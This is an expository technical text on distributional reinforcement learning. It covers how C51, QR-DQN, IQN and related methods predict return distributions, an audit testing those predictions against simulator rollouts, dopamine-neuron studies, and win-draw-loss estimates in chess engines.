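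As in C51, the targets come from the next state. The algorithm computes a target r + γθ from each of the 200 values θ for the best next action, then compares every prediction with every target. It doesn't have to project the targets onto fixed atoms. In the example above, every target is exactly 1.2, so the variance stays at zero.

This design handles rare events poorly. The bet described earlier pays 100 with probability 0.95 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.05. A perfectly trained network with 20 values puts one at −1,000 and 19 at 100, which gives the correct mean of 45. A network with only five values estimates the quantiles at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, which are all 100, so its forecast omits the loss and its mean rises to 100. Even with 200 values, a disaster with a probability below 0.25% can leave all of them unchanged.

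The version of QR-DQN with the better Atari scores replaces the pinball loss with a squared error for differences smaller than 1, keeping the same unequal weights. Squared errors with unequal weights produce expectiles, which balance the average size of the errors on each side, instead of quantiles, which balance their number. Suppose an action ends the game with a reward of 0 or 1, each with probability 50%. The 10% quantile is 0, but the 10% expectile is 0.1, and the 200 outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Treating them as quantiles gives a variance of 0.083, a third of the true 0.25.

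Dabney and colleagues tested the version with the pure pinball loss in a small gridworld with random wind. They kept the policy fixed and compared the learned distribution at the starting square with the returns from 1,000 rollouts. The gap between the two shrank during training, but this task is far simpler than Atari. The next section covers a 2026 audit of agents of this kind.

### IQN: any quantile on request

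An implicit quantile network (IQN) takes the quantile level τ, a number between 0 and 1, as an input. In the version Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) built in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, one part of the network turns the game screen into a vector of features, and another turns τ into a vector of the same length using 64 cosine functions of τ. The network multiplies the two vectors element by element, and its last layers convert the product into the estimated τ-quantile of each action's return.

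For each training step, the algorithm draws several random levels for the current state and several more for the next state. It then compares every resulting pair using the same smoothed pinball loss as QR-DQN. Eight levels per state gave most of the benefit. To choose an action, the agent averages the values at 32 random levels.

The network no longer has a fixed limit on how rare an event it can represent, since it can be queried for the 0.01% quantile. But only one in 10,000 training draws falls below that level, so the estimate may rest on very little data. The design also doesn't force higher levels to give higher values, so the 5% quantile can come out above the 10% quantile, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

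### Calculating risk from the outputs

The mean, the variance and the chance of falling below a threshold c follow from any of these outputs. Another common measure is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average outcome in the worst share α of cases:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(τ) dτ

where q(τ) is the τ-quantile. In the table, p_i is the probability that C51 gives to atom z_i, θ_i is one of QR-DQN's N values, q(τ) is IQN's output and m is the mean.

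| | C51 | QR-DQN | IQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean m | Σ p_i z_i | (1/N) Σ θ_i | Average of q(τ) for random τ between 0 and 1 |
| Variance | Σ p_i (z_i − m)² | (1/N) Σ (θ_i − m)² | Average of (q(τ) − m)² for the same τ |
| Chance of a return below c | Sum of p_i over atoms below c | Share of the θ_i below c | Share of the sampled q(τ) below c |
| CVaR at level α | Average over the lowest atoms that together hold probability α, counting only part of the last one if necessary | Average of the lowest αN values | Average of q(τ) for random τ between 0 and α |

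For the bet on 100 or −1,000, the standard deviation is about 240. Half of the worst tenth of cases end at −1,000 and the other half at 100, so the 10% CVaR is −450. The alternative, a certain 45, has a CVaR of 45. An overseer who compared 10% quantiles would prefer the bet, since its 10% quantile is 100. CVaR averages over the whole tail, so it includes losses rarer than α.

Some agents predict costs, so their worst outcomes have the highest values. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore draws the quantile levels for its CVaR from the upper end of the range, between α and 1.

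All of these figures are calculated for an agent that follows a particular policy after the first action. In ordinary training, that policy is to take the action with the highest mean return at every later step. The prediction therefore applies if an overseer picks only the first action by its CVaR, but the distribution of returns will be different if the overseer continues to overrule the agent.

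The distributions also leave out epistemic uncertainty. Bellemare and colleagues stress that Z describes only randomness in the agent's interaction with its environment, part of which comes from what the agent can't see. In Pong, the exact moment of a reward depends on internal variables that don't appear on the screen, and C51 predicted two separate peaks, one for a reward that had already arrived and one for a reward still to come. The network also outputs a distribution in unfamiliar states, but this training doesn't teach it to make the distribution wider there.

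### Agents that choose by the mean alone

C51, QR-DQN and standard IQN learn a distribution and then choose the action with the highest mean. Such an agent would be indifferent between the bet and the certain 45, even if it had learned both distributions perfectly. An overseer can read the 5% chance of disaster from the agent's output, but this chance affects the agent's choice only through the mean. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, a return distribution implies no attitude to risk without a rule for turning it into a single score.

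IQN makes such a rule easy to add. If the agent averages only over quantile levels between 0 and α, it ranks actions by CVaR, so the shape of the distribution influences its choices. *Risk-averse policies for natural gas futures trading using distributional reinforcement learning* (2025) uses this method for trading agents. Dabney and colleagues tried several rules with IQN on six Atari games. Risk-averse agents scored much higher than the standard agent on two games, but the agent that averaged over only the worst 10% of the distribution did worse on two others. The researchers couldn't say why caution helped, but they suggested that agents that stay alive longer often collect more reward.

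It might seem that a high score shows that the distribution is accurate. The median Atari score of C51 was 178% of the human baseline, compared with 79% for DQN, the standard agent it was based on. However, Lyle and colleagues prove that distributional and ordinary methods often behave identically. They imagine two learners that receive exactly the same experience, one of which learns averages and the other distributions. If the averages agree at the start, they agree after an update too, because

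E[R + γZ(S′, A′)] = E[R] + γE[Q(S′, A′)]

and the projection preserves the mean. Two agents that choose by the mean will then take the same actions forever. The result holds for several common learning rules when the agent stores a separate estimate for each state and action, and for one kind of update when the predictions are linear functions of fixed features. It holds whatever spread the distributional learner starts with, so two such learners could disagree completely about risk without any difference in their behaviour.

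The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, where Lyle and colleagues show that the averages can come to differ. In their experiments with linear predictions on two control tasks, the ordinary agent learned faster than the distributional ones. When they trained a two-layer network to supply the features, a C51-style agent generally did better than DQN. They explain this result by arguing that predicting a distribution helps the network's early layers learn useful features. This benefit would not require the distribution to be accurate.

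### When the spread is a design setting

Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, provide further evidence that the gains don't depend on modelling risk. Their preferred method, HL-Gauss, has the network output a probability for each of many return values, as C51 does. But the algorithm builds the training target by placing a bell curve around an ordinary estimate of the average return and assigning each value the share of the curve that falls near it. The designer chooses the curve's standard deviation, σ. The default, 0.75 times the spacing between values, spreads the probability over about six of them.

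HL-Gauss outperformed C51 across 60 Atari games. Training the same probability output with an ordinary squared error on its mean brought no improvement, so the log score seems to be responsible for most of the gain. It helps partly by making training less sensitive to noise. The standard setup has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action at each step, and without this randomness, HL-Gauss no longer beat the squared error.

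An engineer would be badly misled by reading the output of HL-Gauss as a return distribution. Consider again a certain return of 5 and an even gamble between 0 and 10. Ignoring the discount, an action that always leads to the certain return gets the same target as one that always leads to the gamble, a narrow bell curve around 5. Randomness in the next step can widen the learned output, because different transitions produce different targets, but the method averages over any later randomness. Interpreting a network's probabilities over returns therefore requires knowing how its training targets were made.

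### Forecasting future states

Even an accurate return distribution covers only the outcomes that the reward function counts. If the reward function ignores a hazard, the hazard is missing from the return distribution. Two very different futures with the same return are also indistinguishable. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that predicts which states the agent will visit and applies the reward afterwards.

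The starting point is the successor measure, which gives the average share of time that the agent will spend in each region of the environment, with later steps discounted. An average share of 10% in a dangerous region could mean that every run spends a tenth of its time there, or that one run in ten never leaves. To separate these cases, Wiltzer and colleagues define a share for each individual run:

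M(S) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γᵗ 1[X_t ∈ S]

where X_t is the state at step t, S is a region, and the bracket is 1 if the state lies in the region and 0 otherwise. The distributional successor measure is the probability distribution of M over runs. For any reward r that depends only on the state, the return of a run is the average of r under M, divided by 1 − γ. Someone can therefore choose a reward after training and calculate its return distribution without further learning.

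Their example is a T-shaped maze in which the agent turns back with probability 1/6, goes right with probability 1/2 and goes left with probability 1/3. Suppose that γ is 0.9, that a run that turns left spends half of its discounted time in the left arm, and that an overseer later assigns a reward of −1 to each step there. Such a run has a return of −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5, and the others have a return of 0. The distributional version gives a one-third chance of −5, whereas the ordinary successor measure gives only the average, −1.67.

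In practice, the researchers train a fixed number of generative models, each of which produces sample states from one possible future. The models have equal weight, like the values in QR-DQN, so a future whose probability is less than one divided by the number of models can appear only blended with other futures. Training compares the set of models for the current state with a target set built from the next state, using a distance between the states that the models in each set generate.

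The method predicted return distributions for new rewards on a pendulum and a windy gridworld. Its predictions were much closer to the distributions from real rollouts than those of a learned step-by-step simulator, whose errors accumulated over long runs. They were also closer than those of an ensemble of separately trained models. In the gridworld, the wind could drive the agent into different corners, but all members of the ensemble predicted nearly the same average future. For one new reward there, one policy had the better mean and another the better CVaR at the 40% level, and the method ranked them correctly on both.

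The method doesn't work if the reward itself is random. Its generative models are separate from the agent and learn from records of the agent's behaviour. In the previous section's terms, they estimate outcome frequencies, which aren't necessarily what the agent expects.

### Decoding reward distributions from neurons

Neuroscientists have decoded reward distributions from groups of neurons with different biases, even though brains don't have an output layer with labelled quantiles. In the theory behind this decoding, each neuron holds a prediction V. When a reward R arrives, the prediction moves by α⁺(R − V) if the reward is better than predicted and by α⁻(R − V) if it is worse. The prediction settles at the level-τ expectile of the reward distribution, where τ = α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻).

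If the reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability, a pessimistic neuron with τ = 0.2 learns to predict 2, a balanced one predicts 5 and an optimistic one with τ = 0.8 predicts 8. If the reward is always 5, all three predict 5. The differences between the neurons' predictions reveal the distribution, which no single neuron represents.

To decode the distribution, researchers need two measurements for each neuron. The reversal point, which estimates V, is the reward at which the neuron's response changes from below its baseline to above it. The asymmetry, which estimates τ, is how steeply the response changes above that point relative to below it. Researchers then use a computer to search for a reward distribution whose expectiles at the estimated levels match the measured reversal points.

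In 2020, Dabney and a different group of colleagues applied this method to dopamine neurons in mice that received seven amounts of reward, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. According to Louie's (2022) summary in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, the neurons had different reversal points, those with higher reversal points responded more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, and the decoding recovered the distribution of rewards.

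Louie then showed that the same pattern can arise without separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. In this model, each neuron's response to reward levels off as the reward grows, and neurons differ only in where this happens. With 40 simulated neurons, the same number as in the mouse data, the decoding recovered symmetric, skewed and multi-peaked distributions. Successful decoding therefore shows that the responses contain information about the distribution, but not how the neurons acquired it.

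*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (Muller, Butler et al., 2024) looked for similar biases in two macaques that chose between pictures with different chances of a reward. In the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in learning and decisions, 41 of 213 neurons signalled the difference between actual and expected reward. Reversal points from one half of the trials correlated with those from the other half (R = 0.44), so the differences between neurons were not only noise. Reversal points also correlated across two sets of pictures (R = 0.41), so a preference for particular images does not explain the differences. As the theory predicts, neurons that responded more strongly to good surprises had higher reversal points (R = 0.41). In a second task, in which the value of each picture kept changing, neurons differed consistently in whether they learned faster from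 good or bad surprises (R = 0.62 between halves of the data). Two other prefrontal regions showed no clear pattern, but few of their neurons carried the relevant signal.

Lowet and colleagues (2025) gave mice rewards whose mean and variance were varied independently. They found that neurons in the striatum, a region that receives dopamine, encoded the variance as well as the mean. When the researchers destroyed the dopamine inputs, the representation of the distribution became disorganised, but the neurons still encoded the mean.

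## Testing a return distribution against what the environment does

Experimenters could easily check the reward distributions they decoded from dopamine neurons, because they had set the rewards themselves. Nobody knows a game-playing agent's return distribution in advance, because it depends on the game's randomness and on everything the agent does later, but researchers can estimate it with a simulator. They put the agent in a state, force the action in question, let the agent play on and record the return. After enough repetitions, the recorded returns approximate the true distribution.

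Dabney and colleagues did this in their windy gridworld for QRTD, a relative of QR-DQN that evaluates a fixed policy, and the learned distribution approached the true one. Théate, Wehenkel and colleagues (2021) got worse results in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*. They trained C51, QR-DQN, IQN and FQF (a relative of IQN that also learns which quantile levels to use) in a 7×7 gridworld with a target, a trap, and random moves and rewards. All four agents found an optimal policy. The researchers plotted each agent's learned distribution against simulated returns at one state. C51's was roughly right, but the other three were clearly inaccurate.

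Théate and colleagues think quantile methods lose the separate peaks because they average the quantiles of the possible next states instead of mixing the states' return distributions. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. Averaging the two states' matching quantiles gives 5 at every level. This gives the right mean but misses both real outcomes. Their own quantile-based algorithm works this way, and it did lose the separate peaks. The explanation less clearly applies to QR-DQN, which compares every prediction with every target and so should put half its values at 0 and half at 10. Théate and colleagues judged the fit by eye at a single state and called for a quantitative test of accuracy.

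Later comparisons also found errors in the predicted distributions. On a simulated robot task in *Value Flows* (2025), C51 predicted a noisy distribution with many peaks, while another method's prediction collapsed to a single peak. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) used a chain of states with a reward only at the end, and found that one training objective could collapse the whole distribution while the predicted mean stayed about right.

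### The excess Wasserstein gap

A distribution can be wrong in ways that never affect a decision. Prasad (2026), in *Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, therefore tested only the part that would matter to someone choosing between two actions. The measure starts from the Wasserstein distance, which is the average difference between the two actions' quantiles at the same levels. If the network gives N quantiles θ_i for each action,

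W₁ = (1/N) Σ |θ_i(a₁) − θ_i(a₂)|

Some of this distance may arise simply because one action is better on average. Subtracting the difference between the means, μ₁ and μ₂, leaves the excess Wasserstein gap:

Δ = W₁ − |μ₁ − μ₂|

If one option always pays 0.5 and a gamble pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, the lower half of the gamble's quantiles are 0 and the upper half are 1. Each differs from 0.5 by 0.5, so W₁ = 0.5. Both options have a mean of 0.5, so Δ = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. If the gamble paid 1 or 2 instead, W₁ would be ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1.5 = 1. The means would also differ by 1, so Δ would be 0. The second gamble is just as random as the first, but it always pays more than 0.5, so even the most cautious person would take it.

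The general case works the same way. Let U be the average amount by which the first action's quantiles exceed the second's, counting levels where they don't as zero, and let L be the same average with the actions swapped. Then W₁ = U + L and the means differ by |U − L|, so the gap is Δ = 2 × min(U, L). It is zero exactly when one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile. When it is positive, there is a trade-off, meaning that each action is better in some part of the distribution. A cautious overseer may then choose differently from an agent that maximises the mean.

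### The audit step by step

Prasad trained agents on three games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a 10×10 grid. The games repeat the agent's previous action 10% of the time and make objects appear at random. The audit of each trained agent had four steps:

1. The agent played, with 5% of its actions chosen at random, until it had visited 2,000 different states. The program computed Δ in each state from the network's outputs for the two actions with the highest predicted means, and ranked the states by it.
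2. From each of seven bands of the ranking, running from the top 0.5% to the bottom half, it picked seven states, or 49 in total.
3. For each of the two actions in each of these states, it ran 2,000 rollouts from saved copies of the simulator. Every rollout began with the chosen action and then followed the agent's policy until the game ended or 1,000 steps had passed.
4. It computed Δ again from the recorded returns and compared this measured gap with the predicted one.

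Two situations can look the same to the agent even when the simulator's hidden variables differ. In the Tiger problem, for example, the tiger may be behind different doors in two saved games. To cover such differences, the program saved copies from up to 16 visits to each state.

The comparison uses two statistical tests. The first confirms a trade-off if the measured gap is larger than chance alone would produce. The program estimates the effect of chance by repeatedly splitting the rollouts of a single action into random halves and computing Δ between them. The second test refutes a prediction that exceeds the 97.5th percentile of the measured gap, which the program estimates by resampling the rollouts. Some of the hundreds of tests would succeed by chance, so a standard correction limits the expected share of false positives to 10%.

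Confirmation depends only on the rollouts, so it shows that a state contains a real trade-off regardless of what the network predicted there. Refutation shows that the predicted trade-off is too large. A very small predicted trade-off can't be refuted even if it is wrong, because it is within the measurement error.

### Two errors that produced convincing results

Prasad ran two earlier versions of the audit that gave clear but wrong answers. The first error came from copying the simulator. A full copy includes the random-number generator, so all the rollouts from one copy produced the same future. The measured returns hardly varied, which made every predicted risk appear to be false. The error became apparent because a game with randomly appearing objects had become perfectly predictable. Giving each copy a new random seed before its rollout fixes this.

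The second error had the opposite effect. Two samples from the same distribution almost always differ, which makes the measured gap between them greater than zero. Suppose three rollouts of one action return 1, 4 and 7, and three rollouts of an equivalent action return 2, 4 and 6. The means are equal, but the quantiles differ by 1, 0 and 1, so Δ = 0.67 even though there is no trade-off.

With 200 rollouts per action in a Breakout state with highly variable returns, this noise alone produced an average gap of about 0.07, and one gap in twenty exceeded about 0.22. The early audit counted any gap above 0.05 as real and marked two thirds of the predictions as confirmed. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so it is about 3.2 times smaller with 2,000 rollouts than with 200. In the final audit, the threshold for confirmation was about 0.07 in a typical state.

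### Results on MinAtar

The audit covered 33 training runs, 15 with QR-DQN and nine each with C51 and IQN. The table shows how many predicted trade-offs the audit refuted in the top 2% of each agent's ranking and in the rest. The last column gives the average correlation between predicted and measured gaps.

| Agent | Game | Refuted, top 2% | Refuted, rest | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | Breakout | 84% | 20% | 0.02 |
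| QR-DQN | Seaquest | 84% | 15% | −0.01 |
| QR-DQN | Asterix | 66% | 5% | −0.04 |
| C51 | Breakout | 81% | 10% | 0.02 |
| C51 | Seaquest | 95% | 16% | 0.05 |
| C51 | Asterix | 57% | 5% | −0.11 |
| IQN | Breakout | 64% | 7% | 0.08 |
| IQN | Seaquest | 79% | 7% | −0.11 |
| IQN | Asterix | 40% | 8% | −0.08 |

The audit confirmed no trade-off in any of the 1,617 states. Nine of the 735 QR-DQN states passed the test when Prasad analysed each run separately, but none passed after the correction for all the states of a game. Hidden variables don't explain the refutations, which were about as common or more common in states where the agent's view nearly determined the distribution of returns.

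The clearest failures are Breakout states in which the agent can no longer reach the ball. All 2,000 rollouts of either action have exactly the same return, yet the network predicts two wide distributions that cross, with a gap of up to 0.44. Chance in the game can't explain this spread, because the outcome is already fixed. States like this made up 20% of the top-ranked Breakout states for QR-DQN.

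More training did not make QR-DQN's strong predictions more reliable. Between 500,000 and 3 million steps, its average score on Breakout rose from 8.6 to 14.4, but the share of strong predictions refuted went from 81% to 83%, and the average predicted gap in the top 2% grew from 0.135 to 0.181. The false trade-offs were also specific to each network. When Prasad gave the same state to networks trained from different random seeds, they typically predicted only about 4% of the original gap. This suggests the gaps come from accidents of training. If so, ranking states by predicted gap puts the largest accidents at the top, where an overseer would look first.

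The same problem appeared in a pretrained QR-DQN agent for the full Atari version of Breakout. The audit refuted all 14 of its strongest predictions, which averaged 0.184, while the measured average was 0.000. For the Seaquest agent, it refuted only 2 of 14, because most of the predictions were too small to test. Both agents had trained without randomly repeated actions, so they had little chance to learn about real risk. Prasad tried to train new agents with repeated actions, but they didn't reach competitive scores within the computing budget.

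### Choosing the safer action

False gaps would do little harm if the predicted distributions still showed which of two actions was safer. Prasad tested this in top-ranked states where the rollouts showed a clear difference in CVaR, the average return in the worst tenth of cases. The table shows how often the truly safer action had the higher predicted CVaR, and how often it had the higher predicted mean.

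| Agent | Game | Chosen by CVaR | Chosen by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | Breakout | 81% | 44% |
| QR-DQN | Seaquest | 34% | 63% |
| QR-DQN | Asterix | 52% | 48% |
| C51 | Breakout | 65% | 71% |
| C51 | Seaquest | 28% | 56% |
| C51 | Asterix | 36% | 57% |
| IQN | Breakout | 79% | 42% |
| IQN | Seaquest | 51% | 49% |
| IQN | Asterix | 47% | 73% |

On Breakout, choosing QR-DQN's actions by predicted CVaR gave a true CVaR that averaged only 0.20 below the best available, compared with 1.36 when choosing by predicted mean. On Seaquest, choosing by predicted CVaR did worse than choosing by predicted mean, with a shortfall of 0.65 against 0.30, and its choices were significantly worse than chance. An overseer who had only the network's outputs could not have known in which game the predicted CVaR was reliable. These results come from only 27 states for Breakout and 35 for Seaquest, but IQN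 gave almost exactly the same result on Breakout.

The Breakout result is surprising because the audit found no trade-offs there. If the safer action had a lower true mean, a CVaR difference of 1.36 would imply a gap of at least 2 × 0.1 × 1.36 = 0.27, which the audit should usually have detected. The action with the higher predicted mean was therefore probably both riskier and worse on average. The lower part of the predicted distribution seems to have retained information, lost in the predicted mean, about which action was better.

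### A control with known risks

An audit might confirm no trade-offs because it cannot detect real ones. To rule this out, Prasad built RiskyGrid, a corridor of ten steps. At each step, the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 or a gamble that pays 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g with equal probability. The agent can see the gamble's size, g, which varies between 0 and 2 along the corridor. The two actions always have the same mean reward, so they differ only in risk.

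The audit of QR-DQN agents on RiskyGrid confirmed a trade-off in 143 of 147 states (97%), and g was 0 in the other four. Predicted and measured gaps correlated at 0.92. The action with the higher predicted CVaR was safer in at least 99% of the states with a clear difference.

A second version used much smaller gambles:

| Gamble size g | States | Confirmed | Measured gap | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
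| 0 | 10 | 10% | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 100% | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 100% | 0.082 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 96% | 0.148 | 0.060 |
| 0.4 | 93 | 100% | 0.350 | 0.165 |

The audit can evidently detect small trade-offs. The agents ranked the trade-offs well, with a correlation of 0.89, but predicted each gap to be less than half its actual size.

### Attempts at repair

Prasad tried several fixes for the MinAtar agents. The first was to train QR-DQN to choose actions by the CVaR of the worst quarter of its predicted returns, so that the shape of the distribution affected its behaviour. The audit still refuted 88% to 98% of the strongest predictions and confirmed no trade-offs.

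Another attempt averaged the quantiles of five networks, which should cancel some of the quirks of each. The share refuted fell from 95% to 81% on Breakout and from 95% to 57% on Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% on Seaquest. The audit confirmed real trade-offs in eight Breakout states this time, but the correlation between predicted and measured gaps was still only 0.14 on Breakout and no higher on the other games.

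Recalibration corrects a network's outputs without changing the network. Prasad used some of the audited states to fit the best curve that converts predicted gaps into measured ones while preserving their order, then applied it to the remaining states. On RiskyGrid, the corrected predictions still identified 99% of the real trade-offs. On the version with small gambles, the correction roughly doubled the predictions that had been too low. On MinAtar, it shrank the strongest predictions to between 12% and 22% of their original size. The refuted share fell from 82% to 23% on Breakout, but the corrected predictions no longer identified any real trade-off. They had become much like the constant 70% forecast, which is calibrated but uninformative.

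Training the output directly on simulated returns reduced the average distance between predicted and true quantiles from 2.13 to 1.12 in states not used for training, so the network can represent the true distributions better than it does after ordinary training. But the share of refuted gaps did not fall. A gap is a small difference between two large distributions, and about 24 training states per agent were too few for the network to predict it accurately in other states.

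Prasad also could not find a sign in the outputs that a prediction was wrong. A classifier that used 13 features of the predicted distributions, such as their width and skew, identified refuted predictions with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.92. But the size of the predicted gap alone reached 0.92, largely because the test can only refute predictions of a large gap.

### Unreliable everywhere, or only where risk is small?

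These results may mean that the networks' predictions about risk contain no useful information, which is the interpretation Prasad favours. Alternatively, the networks may predict modest trade-offs where there are hardly any real ones, but would track large ones if they existed.

Much of the MinAtar evidence fits both readings. If real trade-offs are close to zero in every state, the measured gaps are mostly noise, and even an excellent predictor would show a correlation near zero. Prasad also shuffled each agent's predictions among its audited states. The audit refuted 81% of the strongest shuffled predictions, compared with 79% of the originals, so the agents placed their predictions no better than chance. But in a game without trade-offs, no placement is better than another. Recalibration should also shrink every prediction towards zero in such a game.

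Prasad accepts that the games may contain few real trade-offs but argues, correctly, that the refutations hold anyway. The network predicted risks that did not exist, most clearly when the ball was already lost, and its predictions would have misled an overseer who took them literally.

RiskyGrid supports the more favourable reading, but it is a very easy test because the agent sees the size of each gamble and receives the result immediately. In most environments, risk comes from long sequences of events. The network has to learn about this risk by passing predictions back from state to state, and errors can accumulate in the process. The audit includes no environment with large risks of this kind.

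Even if the favourable reading is right, the size of a predicted gap does not reliably show whether the risk is real. A real gamble of 0.4 on RiskyGrid produced an average predicted gap of 0.165, while the top predictions on Breakout averaged 0.181 and were mostly false. The comparison is rough because the games have different ranges of returns, but it suggests that an overseer should check a predicted trade-off with rollouts before acting on it.

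### Risks outside the audit

The audit compares only the two actions with the highest predicted means, so it rarely includes an action that the agent predicts will go badly. Its results are therefore compatible with C51 making informative predictions for the losing actions in Space Invaders.

Rare disasters are also hard to detect this way. An action with a 1% chance of losing 3 points, offset by slightly higher returns the rest of the time, has a gap of only 2 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.06, which is below the typical threshold for confirmation. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, there is an 82% probability that the disaster never occurs in 2,000 rollouts.

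More basically, the audit doesn't test the overall spread of returns. Suppose both actions in a state lead to the same 50/50 gamble between 0 and 10. The gap between them is zero, just as it would be if both led to a guaranteed 5. An overseer who wants to halt the agent in dangerous states needs to distinguish these two cases, and the audit doesn't show whether the network's predicted variance would do so.

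*Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some evidence on spread from agents that control simulated robots. Haußmann and Kandemir froze each trained policy and compared the predicted distributions with returns from rollouts. On HalfCheetah, a running task, IQN predicted a standard deviation about 2.0 times the true value. Three other kinds of distributional agent also overestimated it, by factors of 1.4 to 1.6.

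The predicted means had a larger error. For IQN, the range that should have contained the middle 80% of returns contained only 5% of them, because the training method used for all these agents biases the means. When Haußmann and Kandemir removed this bias, the range contained 97% of returns, too many because the predicted spread was too wide.

These figures summarise whole training runs. A ratio of 2.0 could come from a network that predicts twice the true standard deviation in every state, in which case halving its predictions would correct it. It could also come from a network that predicts the same spread everywhere, which rescaling would not make useful. Distinguishing the two requires the correlation between predicted and true variance across states, which neither study reports. Prasad has released the trained agents and the raw returns for every audited state, so this test would need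 no new rollouts on MinAtar.

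## Reading win, draw and loss estimates from game-playing networks

In chess, an outcome distribution needs only the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Developers of chess programs call these three probabilities a WDL estimate. It is much simpler than the return distributions of the MinAtar agents, and every finished game provides a result to compare it with.

### From one value to three probabilities

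AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, outputs a single value for each position, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), with a draw counted as 0. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, originally did the same. Its software began supporting networks that predict wins, draws and losses separately in February 2019, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*. All its networks since July 2019 make these separate predictions, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*.

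The part of the network called the WDL head makes this prediction. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines a network whose WDL head reduces the activations at each of the 64 squares to 32 numbers. The head combines all 2,048 numbers into 128, then computes one score each for a win, a draw and a loss. A final step converts the three scores into probabilities that add up to one.

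The training data come from games the program plays against itself. It chooses each move with a tree search, which tries out continuations and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. When a game ends, its result becomes the label for the positions in it, and training improves the head's log score on these labels. The score is best when the head outputs the frequency of each result among positions it can't distinguish. AlphaZero trains its value output on squared error instead, which is lowest when the output equals the average result.

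### The same expected score with different risks

A win in chess is worth 1 point, a draw ½ and a loss 0. An example of engine output from Leela Chess Zero contains the line "wdl 395 324 281", which gives the three probabilities in thousandths. The expected score is

0.395 × 1 + 0.324 × ½ + 0.281 × 0 = 0.557

and the variance is the average squared score minus the square of the average:

0.395 × 1² + 0.324 × (½)² − 0.557² = 0.166

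Another position might lead to 114 wins, 886 draws and no losses in a thousand games. Its expected score is also 0.557, but its variance is only 0.025. The variance is m(1 − m) − D/4, where m is the expected score and D is the probability of a draw, so for a given expected score, more draws make the result more predictable.

| Wins | Draws | Losses | Expected score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
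| 557 | 0 | 443 | 0.557 | 0.247 |
| 395 | 324 | 281 | 0.557 | 0.166 |
| 114 | 886 | 0 | 0.557 | 0.025 |

A network with a single value output would give W − L = 0.114 for all three positions. This value does not determine the draw probability, because W − L = 0.114 and W + D + L = 1 are two equations with three unknowns. Any draw probability from 0 to 0.886 satisfies them. For a value v the upper limit is 1 − |v|, so the value closely constrains the draw probability only when one side is almost certain to win.

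Two drawn games from the 17th season of the Top Chess Engine Championship show how Leela's win, draw and loss estimates can distinguish games that a single value near zero would describe in the same way. In game 53, the rival program Stockfish rated the position as exactly equal from move 22 to the end, while Leela gave both sides solid winning chances and put the probability of a draw below 50% until move 50. In game 71, Leela rated a draw as very likely from early on. The two results can't show whether Leela's estimates were accurate.

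Leela's search does not use the distinction. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* explains that the search still works with one number per position, in the simplest case W − L, so it treats the three rows of the table as equal. In 2020 the developers added a setting that changes the value of a draw. If a draw counts as a loss, the second row is worth 0.395 points and the third only 0.114. They hoped the setting would make Leela choose sharper openings when it needed to win, but it had little effect on which openings Leela chose.

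### What the probabilities mean in a game without chance

Chess involves no chance, and with perfect play every position is a win, a draw or a loss. A player who had solved the game would give that result a probability of 100%. A network's lower probabilities reflect the mistakes that players make and its inability to work out the position.

In its training games, Leela also adds noise to its search and picks some moves at random, so that the games cover a variety of positions. Sandmann and colleagues point out that the head therefore estimates results under that kind of play rather than evaluating the position objectively. The developers have tried to make the estimates more realistic by adjusting how random the moves are and correcting the training data for the blunders that randomness causes.

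A WDL estimate is meant to match outcome frequencies, in the sense used for the Tiger problem, but in games between particular players. It also depends on which positions are grouped together. A contributor to the forum thread *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output* makes this point about Stockfish, whose estimates depend on the features its developers chose and the collection of games they used.

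Stockfish evaluates a position with one number, then converts it to probabilities. According to Stockfish's *WDL model*, an advantage of 1.00 means a 50% chance of winning at move 32 when the program plays against itself at a set speed. The developers fit the conversion formula to test games. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240121-1145* (2024), they choose the coefficients that make the observed results most probable, which is the same as minimising the log score. Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model* reports that for a later update they kept only games between versions of nearly equal strength.

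An advantage of 1.00 would mean something else for other players. One version of Stockfish's model, quoted in *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations*, gives it a 49.7% chance of a win, a 50.3% chance of a draw and no chance of a loss, for an expected score of about 0.75. The chess site Lichess uses a curve based on human games. With the formula in *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, the same advantage is worth

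1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × 100)) = 0.59

Both figures can be right, because a human player with an extra pawn often goes wrong later and Stockfish rarely does.

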